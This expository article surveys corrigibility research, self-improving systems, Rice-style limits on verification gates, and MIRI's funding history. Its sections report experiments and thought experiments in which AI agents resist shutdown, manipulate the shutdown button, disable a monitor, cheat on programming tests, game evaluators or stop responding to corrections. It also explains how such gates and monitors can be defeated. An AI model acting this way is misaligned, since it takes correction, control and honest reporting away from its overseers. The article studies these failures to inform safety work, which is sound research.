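An agent certain that nobody will press the button has no reason to build machines that respond to it. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it gains 0.1 units of U_N by leaving out the code that brings the machines to a safe halt, and U_S counts machines that keep running after a press as a loss of 1,000. If the agent is certain there will be no press, it leaves out the code, because it expects never to incur the loss.

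| | Machines that halt | Machines that ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if unpressed | 10 | 10.1 |
| U_S if pressed | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9 | 1,010.1 |
| Total if pressed | 10 | **10.1** |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the loss, so the agent leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues proved that it does so however small the saving and however large the loss. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own program. Arbital's reference article *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch through self-modification first among the aims of this line of research. Armstrong had already warned that indifference might not survive self-improvement.

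This failure is hard to repair because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. A true U_N-maximiser would take the saving, so an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour must sometimes do worse by U_N. The requirements do not specify how much worse. Allowing an unlimited loss would be a bad answer, since the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

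### Pressing the button to avoid bad news

The agent also violates the second and third requirements, in a less obvious way. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E(U_N | unpressed) is 10, and the agent builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

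An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever it gets bad news, so that people shut it down. If it expected people to shut it down after very good news, it would want to change those people. Soares and colleagues likened this reasoning to evidential decision theory. They suggested that the agent might instead consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, without treating that as evidence about the coin.

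Other versions also had faults. According to Soares and colleagues, the one in Armstrong's 2015 paper avoids the problem with successors but can make the agent accept bad gambles, as if its beliefs were wrong. In the Stanford talk that MIRI published, Yudkowsky described a search for a policy that is optimal given how likely that policy makes a button press, but often no such policy exists.

All these proposals also take U_S for granted, although a safe shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once, and it might have to keep running for days to take the building down.

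### Thornley's three theorems

These results are about agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that similar difficulties affect a wider class of agents. Thornley's problem, which is narrower than corrigibility, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

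The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it prefers what it expects to follow when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent a press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent:

- has preferences between two prospects that do not depend on what else is available;
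- predicts its own choices at least one step ahead;
- does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results;
- is indifferent when probability shifts between prospects it values equally;
- has transitive preferences, so that if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

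This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare. It also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. For example, an agent might make from 0 to 5 discoveries in either a short life or a long one. If it always prefers more discoveries in a life of a given length, it can value each short life exactly as much as at most one long life. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life.

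The third theorem shows that a patient agent will give up something it values to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent would rather find no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether shutdown comes before or after a step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown before the next step, when it can find 101. A more patient agent will give up more, but an agent without patience is of little use.

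Thornley meant the theorems as a guide to which assumption designers should try to remove. Utility indifference removes the first assumption, because the value of shutting down depends on what else the agent could do. Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button would remove the third. But the agent might learn to dislike only the particular tricks its trainers had penalised, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity.

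Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem ignores what an agent can learn from a shutdown request. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people may want to stop once it hears one. Such an agent also cares whether it has defied a request, so the third assumption does not hold. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the theorem alone to predict catastrophe. It helps designers less, because they want the button mainly for agents that do not care about people in the right way, like the machine that drugs them.

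Experiments with language models released in 2025 partly support both sides. In one that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the experimenters told them to comply, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 almost always did, but xAI's Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

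Thornley's own later proposal removes completeness. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simulated agents to behave this way while collecting coins on a grid, where stepping on a button delays shutdown. Thorstad points out that if the agent can run for two steps or five, it chooses between them at random, however many more coins it could collect in five. The designers wanted the agent to be willing to forgo those extra coins, since it can get them only by delaying its shutdown. This becomes a drawback when people would want the agent to keep working.

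### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted in October 2025, gives a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts changes. It treats a shutdown as one kind of goal update. The construction has three parts:

1. Each action a comes in two versions. In a₀ the agent refuses any update that arrives while it acts, and in a₁ it accepts. Refusing costs nothing.
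2. The designers estimate Q(a₀), the total that the original goal would expect if the agent took the action, refused any update and went on pursuing that goal.
3. The agent receives Q(a₀) as its reward whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. It receives this reward before carrying out the action and cares about no later reward.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour reduces the reward by 1 but lets the robot disable the shutdown signal first. The values for δ = 0.1 are as follows.

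| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | **10** | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | **10.1** |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. It has no reason to make the detour, because its reward is already calculated as if it could refuse without losing anything.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through approved channels. The main theorem is that the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible, where a basic goal is one that does not value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. This follows because the reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused all such updates, so preventing them from taking effect does not change the reward, and the bonus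 makes accepting them strictly better.

Under the theorem, the agent also does as well by its original goal as before, up to the first request for an update. This part also requires that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same action, a condition that resembles the fairness condition in Demski and colleagues' work on self-trust. Hudson expects that exceptions would mostly favour the transformed agent, since people are more willing to cooperate with a machine they can correct.

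The construction avoids the problem with the coin. Building the arm does not improve the expected result of refusing a shutdown, which remains 5 minus the cost of the arm. Hudson's agent reasons about what would happen if it refused, much as Soares and colleagues had suggested. However, it has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so costs nothing, so designers must make sure that every way of blocking them has a cost.

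In the basic version, the agent on the building site would still save its 0.1 units by building machines that ignore the button. Hudson therefore adds a penalty for creating agents that are not corrigible, larger than any possible gain from doing so, and lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates. A second theorem shows that, with the corrected goal, each agent passes corrigibility on to the agents it creates, without end. The theorem assumes that the designers already know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests, as a short-term approximation, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation has the weakness that Soares and colleagues saw in penalties, because the agent still gains from building such machines in any way the approximation doesn't cover. The theorem also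 guarantees equal performance only in comparison with an agent already subject to the penalty, so it does not show that requiring obedient successors leaves performance unchanged.

In a simulated grid where shutdown requests came 90 per cent of the time, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in two versions of the test. Agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when instructed to pursue the transformed goal. These instructions made the models accept oversight, but they still cheated in 92 per cent of cases.

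### What each result assumes

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the agent five utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure higher on the list. The agent waits for human approval before each action. Nayebi also proved that no single reward added up over time can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain broad class. The proof assumes that the agent gives later rewards some weight, so it does not cover Hudson's agent, which gives them none.

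| Result | Agent's knowledge | Environment | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (Soares and colleagues) | Correct expectations for both positions of the button | One action before the button and one after | Agent will pay nothing to keep them obedient |
| Three theorems (Thornley) | Predictions of its own next choice, which may rest on false beliefs | In the first theorem, actions affect only the chance of a press | Outside the problem |
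| Transformation (Hudson) | Good estimates of what would follow if it refused updates | Free refusal, and a cost for every other way of blocking updates | A known list of forbidden actions |
| Ranked utilities (Nayebi) | Estimates with limited errors | A person who can approve or stop each action | Exact copies of the parent's values |

The last two results meet the fourth requirement only by assuming that the agent need not work out whether a successor is corrigible. Hudson's agent is given the answer in advance as a list, and Nayebi's can build only agents that inherit its values. Without that restriction, the question has no general answer, because Nayebi proved that no program can decide for every possible agent and environment whether the agent will ever break the requirements. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a self-improving machine will come up with designs its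 makers did not foresee, and it would still need a way to judge whether a new design will act on the values copied into it.

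## Accepting a change only after a proof or a test

A self-improving machine could use a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change to its design. The gate might require a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement, or it might run the changed program on test problems. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine with a proof gate in 2003, and others have since built systems that use tests instead.

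### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. At the start, one component interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the utility function, the starting program, and whatever the designers know about the environment.

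The searcher produces possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof, until it proves a statement of the form

u(carry out this rewrite now) > u(keep the present program),

where u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then carries out the rewrite.

A machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching, so the right side of the inequality already includes any better rewrite it would find later. A proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative, which is why Schmidhuber called such a rewrite "globally optimal". Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the machine changes its goal only if the change serves its present goal, because both sides use the present utility function.

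The left side includes all the later rewrites that the new program will make. Schmidhuber concluded that a proof about one rewrite automatically covers those that follow. But the successor will choose its rewrites by proof, so to value them the machine has to trust proofs in its own theory, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. The optimality theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, not that they describe the environment correctly. If they don't, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

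The Gödel machine was never practical, partly because its search for proofs is so slow. The searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would have to find the first useful proof with the original searcher.

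A faster proof searcher would not solve the whole problem, because the benefits of most changes do not follow from axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a programming agent built on a language model. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a new tool for running tests, may confuse the model, and the only realistic way to find out is to try it.

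### Benchmarks instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites its own code, but it relies on a test instead of a proof. It starts with one programming agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent analyzes the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

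This requirement is much looser than Schmidhuber's. A new agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because the score affects only how often the system picks it as a parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep weak agents that might lead to better ones. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 problems used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The smaller gain suggests that selecting agents by their scores on 50 problems exaggerated the improvement. Much of the improvement was real, though, since the agent developed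 on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had not been tested on during the search.

Self-modification contributed to these gains. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. But the system could change only the code around the language model, not the model itself or the procedure that maintained the archive and chose the parents.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score did not reliably predict how well its descendants would do. They proposed judging an agent by the combined performance of its descendants. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's machine, but a real system can only estimate it from the descendants produced so far.

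Using such estimates, their machine outperformed earlier methods on SWE-bench and Polyglot with less computing time. The conference version of the paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also reports a test on different problems with a stronger language model, GPT-5, in which the agent matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents.

Another limitation of scores for whole agents is that they do not show how to combine useful parts of different agents, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The paper examines whether programming agents could choose which changes to keep without testing each candidate on a benchmark.

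### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues extended self-modification to the language model itself in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave open models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters access to their own weights, the numbers that training normally sets, and to their marked answers on mathematics problems. They blocked all training methods, so a model had to work out each edit by reasoning about what was wrong and writing code to change the weights.

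In the main experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model could compare its edited and unedited versions on practice problems. Before the model could submit an edit, the system tested it once on reserved problems that the model could not see. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and reduced the number of answers that ran past the length limit.

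The smaller models did much worse in an earlier version of the experiment, which had no test on reserved problems. The smallest made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests and eventually withdrew its edits. The 9-billion-parameter model also added noise, but submitted an edit that its tests did not support. An independent gate would have stopped that edit, which reduced the model's accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

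The 27-billion-parameter model could also repair a copy of itself after the experimenters overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. It identified the damaged matrix and limited the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33 per cent. But the repair changed 19 healthy matrices too. Without those changes, the accuracy would have been 55 per cent, close to the original 58.5 per cent.

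Fan and colleagues describe their method as a step towards recursive self-improvement. They began each session with the original weights, so their experiments show that a model can improve itself once, but not that an edited model can then make a better edit.

### A program that defeats any gate

Benchmarks test a program on a limited set of problems, but designers want to know whether it will be better in every situation it may face. In October 2026, Moser, Frolov and colleagues examined in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any automatic gate could determine this correctly every time.

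Their model treats the present agent p and the proposed replacement q as programs. The gate is a program V that always stops and returns V(p, q) = 1 to accept the replacement or 0 to reject it. Each program has a true score J, which the gate may be unable to calculate. The simplest example is

J(p) = 1 if p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

A gate is sound if it accepts only programs with a higher true score than the present one, and complete if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues proved that no gate is both. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let q be the following program:

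1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so it has accepted a program that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so it has rejected an improvement. The program q has to refer to its own code in step 1, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that this is possible.

The result is closely related to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Being better than a fixed p is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit program that defeats a given gate. They see this as a pure form of a familiar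 problem, in which whatever proposes the changes learns to satisfy the evaluator instead of making real improvements.

It is also impossible to build a machine that finds an improvement whenever its proposals contain one, although this requires less than judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues proved that this holds even for a searcher that can read the code that generates the proposals. They constructed a generator that proposes one program q and then only copies of p. When run, q checks what the searcher chooses from this list and outputs 0 if the choice is q and 1 otherwise. Choosing q is therefore a mistake. If the searcher does not choose q, it misses an improvement, because every other program on the list is p.

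A gate that uses random numbers does no better, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. If such a gate always stops, an ordinary program can work through all its possible coin tosses and return the more likely answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate. Keeping a gate's code secret makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict a secret gate's decisions by watching what it accepts. The theorems do not cover gates that consult people, because those gates are not fixed programs.

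It is easy to meet only one of the two requirements, since a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, but it misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the improvements that a given theory proves. If the proofs missed only finitely many improvements, adding those to the list would give a program that lists all true improvements. No program can do that, because it would have to establish that some programs never output 1.

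### What a test with a time limit can guarantee

Moser and colleagues also showed how to recover both guarantees for a weaker score. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the generator also has a time limit and offers a fixed number of proposals, a searcher can run them all and return one with a higher J_T than the current program, if one exists. The earlier trick no longer works because the special program has to run the searcher, which runs each proposal for up to T steps, so the special program cannot finish within T steps.

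But improving J_T at every step can make the true score worse. Suppose a benchmark has six tasks and a time limit. The original program solves all six, but always too slowly to count. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly and give up on another:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
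| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the measured score, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. No program in the chain refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. With 2k tasks, k updates raise the measured score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k.

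Real benchmarks have limits of this kind. The tests by Fan and colleagues counted an answer only if the model finished within 16,384 tokens, or pieces of text, so an edit that spoiled answers needing more than that would not have lowered the score. This does not mean that the edit spoiled any, and the model's accuracy within the limit certainly improved.

Pu and colleagues cite a study of self-improving systems in which the scores used to accept updates rose while an external measure of correctness fell. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would expose the loss in the table. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the system learned when to expect the longer tests.

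### Staying within programs one can analyse

People had raised Rice's theorem as an objection to self-improving machines long before 2026. Yudkowsky answered, as in his comparison with chips and bridges, that engineers can keep to designs they understand. Schmidhuber had given a similar answer for the Gödel machine, which ignores any improvement it cannot prove. He added that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

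This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorems of Moser and colleagues to object to self-improvement in general. The program q exists only because the gate has to handle every possible program. A gate that accepts only programs written in a restricted form, whose effects it can calculate, doesn't have to classify q correctly, because it can reject q and lose nothing important. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted purposes.

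The drawback is that the machine must give up every improvement outside the restricted class. This loss may be small for ordinary software, but it is large at present for systems built on language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave up proof where the effects of a change on such a model could not be derived.

Schmidhuber also argued that people could do little better when no proof exists. In practice, people accept many changes based on tests, and so do the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines. Limiting the inputs does not help much either if there are still too many to check. The six-task example uses only short, simple programs, so understanding the programs is not enough if the gate compares them by the wrong score.

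### Whether safety survives the next change

A gate might check only that a machine stays safe as it changes, not that each change is an improvement. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proved in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. The proof treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns one program into another. Rice's theorem then applies to the property of remaining safe under that rule, much as it applies to safety itself.

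Even if we consider only finite computers, no general procedure can certify safety across all possible machines, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. The question can be settled for a single machine of fixed size, though the calculation may be too long to carry out. Having another AI check the system does not help either, because any AI capable of judging a general AI would itself need checking.

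The theorem shows that no single method works for every system and every modification. As Gumbau Mezquita says, it does not rule out checking one fixed system at one time. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a property that is undecidable in general may be easy to establish for a well-chosen design.

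For example, suppose safety means never sending a certain command, and all of a machine's output passes through a fixed filter, or shield, that deletes that command. If the machine cannot alter or bypass the filter, it is safe in this sense however much the rest of it changes. Gumbau Mezquita regards such shields as a sacrifice because part of the system can no longer modify itself freely. They also work only against dangers that a filter can recognise.

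### Changes that reduce the ability to learn

A self-modifying machine also has to keep learning from new evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied an agent that, like the Gödel machine, changes itself only after proving that the change increases utility. But this agent considers only the immediate increase, judged on limited evidence. They showed that such changes can undermine the agent's ability to learn, and called this conflict the "utility-learning tension".

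Suppose an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It has ten labelled examples and raises the degree of the polynomial whenever that improves its fit. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten points, even labels chosen by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that the agent will sort the next number correctly.

The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d used like this, it is d + 1. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the family of all rules it could reach through any sequence of self-modifications has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, whatever the source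 of the examples, enough of them will very probably bring the agent's error close to the lowest its rules allow.

Limiting each version's flexibility separately is not enough. A version with only one rule has no flexibility, but an agent that can move between infinitely many such versions may still be able to match any labels.

They proposed a gate that accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must stay within a family of rules that is fixed in advance and has a limited VC dimension. It must also reduce the error on separate test examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error for any rule in the family and τ is the smallest real improvement the designers will accept.

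If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, for example, the measured error has to fall by 0.08. With high probability, mistakes in measuring the old and new versions account for at most 0.06 of this, so each accepted change lowers the true error by at least 0.02. If the error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, the gate will accept at most ten changes.

This avoids the falling true score in the six-task example, but only under strong assumptions. The training and test examples must be drawn independently from the same unchanging source as the cases the agent will meet later. An agent whose actions change its surroundings can break that condition. The gate must also stay fixed, because an agent that can edit it may find that a weaker gate increases its immediate utility. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest protecting the gate from outside or applying a similar gate to changes in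 the gate, but acknowledge that they have not solved the resulting regress.

Their theorem shows that when an agent's reach is unlimited, no guarantee of learning can cover every possible source of examples. Such an agent may still learn well from the examples it meets. Their argument that an agent will expand without limit also assumes that its utility rewards flexibility itself, and designers could avoid giving it such a utility.

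The following year, Wang, Dorchen and Jin applied the idea to human correction in a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new human information after any sequence of permitted changes. An agent that learns both from success at its task and from people's corrections may gradually give less weight to the corrections. It may then perform as well as before, or better, while the same correction changes its behaviour less and less. Such an agent may accept every correction, without the resistance that research on corrigibility tries to prevent, and still learn almost nothing from them.

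A gate that tests only present behaviour would accept these changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose testing whether a modified agent still learns from a batch of corrections before accepting it. They also propose reserving some of the agent's capacity for future corrections. Their evidence so far is a small artificial example in which performance stayed nearly the same while corrections lost their effect. The example shows that good behaviour in tests does not guarantee that people can still correct an agent later, but it does not show how often real self-modifying systems stop responding to corrections.

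## Who continued the work after 2013, who paid for it and how it was judged

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda gave the mathematical programme its lasting form and, in time, its usual name, "agent foundations". They wrote about "aligned" systems where Yudkowsky had written about Friendly ones. Yudkowsky had first defined Friendly AI in terms of benefit to humans. Soares and Fallenstein widened this aim slightly, adding in a footnote that "the interests of sentient beings" would be a more careful phrase than "human interests", because they did not want to help people at the expense of animals, or of sentient machines if anyone built them.

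Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on at once, that few others were working on, and that people could not safely leave to an early AI. A solution also had to help with aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. They thought program verification crucial to very reliable software, but left it out because it was already an active field of research.

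They mostly chose topics already described here: decision theory, logical uncertainty, trust in successors, correction and the learning of values. They added a problem about prediction. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of 1964, a predictor watches a stream of bits from its environment, considers every program that could be producing them, and gives simpler programs more weight. The predictor is outside the world it predicts, and so is Hutter's AIXI, which builds on the same theory. A real machine is part of its world, and the world's physics runs its program. Its hypotheses should therefore include only worlds that contain the machine. Soares and Fallenstein asked which worlds those are and how to rank them by simplicity, but had no answer.

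Soares and Fallenstein based their case against relying on tests on a 2002 experiment. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve, and why that system should be expected to solve it. They thought researchers could study the first question before anyone had built the system.

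Soares became MIRI's executive director. The institute hired Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, who had helped at the April 2013 workshop, and later Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on making systems descended from current machine learning safe, and split its researchers' time between the two agendas.

### The review of 2016

Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the institute to donors in 2012, was by now executive director of Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends large charitable grants. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work so hard to evaluate that it arranged a review of five results from the previous 18 months. MIRI made the selection, but Open Philanthropy asked it to favour newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. The five were:

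- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which implemented a form of self-trust in HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs by computer
- an unpublished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors", a way to judge how well a limited program estimates the answers to hard problems
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor
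- logical induction, which nobody had yet written up

Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the first four, and two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also engaged seven professors of computer science and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, by then one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours on the agenda and its relevance to safety. Several of these judges already had views on the subject, since few people were both qualified to judge the work and new to it. Christiano had worked with MIRI, while Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against its approach at the meeting of October 2013.

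The reviewers considered the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on HOL was an exception, because its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done the work. Opinions on Kosoy's draft varied widely. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that other research looked more promising.

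Soares (2016) replied in detail in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* and accepted much of the criticism. One reviewer had found gaps in the main proof of the paper on delays, and Taylor posted clarifications. Another noted that the HOL paper contained no worked example of a program updating itself. Soares agreed and reported that the follow-up project, which the Future of Life Institute supported, was going slowly because HOL itself needed work.

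He also agreed that neither of Garrabrant's two papers was very compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* presents a method that respects logical relations, so the probabilities of statements known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The method in the paper on delays learns from observed frequencies. The simplest ways of getting these two properties were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

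The outside reviewers never saw that result, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. The verdict on progress therefore rested mainly on the steps towards the programme's best-known theorem rather than on the theorem itself. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence against the work, but MIRI still needed another way to persuade outsiders.

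### The grants

Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) described the $500,000 grant as its largest so far. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. It was unsure of its own assessment, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It wanted more people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of a machine's values in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for time spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's way of communicating, which it believed had often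 made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with it.

A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it wrote that its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but that it saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

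Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Its four general grants to MIRI came to about $14.6 million. The grants do not measure Open Philanthropy's confidence in agent foundations, because MIRI was putting most of its effort into other work when it received the larger ones.

### Whether the mathematics matters for real machines

The reviewers had more serious doubts about the work's relevance than about its quality. One adviser thought the Löbian obstacle was probably not a problem for a machine that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability by the evidence people use. The adviser also expected practical AI to be too poorly understood for anyone to prove strong claims about it.

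Soares agreed with most of this and added that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable machine whose reasoning nobody understood in a principled way, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first.

The work on self-trust had also never depended on a forecast that AI would consist of theorem provers. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the proof-based agent as a simple model and did not predict that Gödel's limits would block AI. Soares explained that MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for statements such as "this program outputs 7". He would gladly have replaced it with something better, and the research on logical uncertainty was an attempt to do so.

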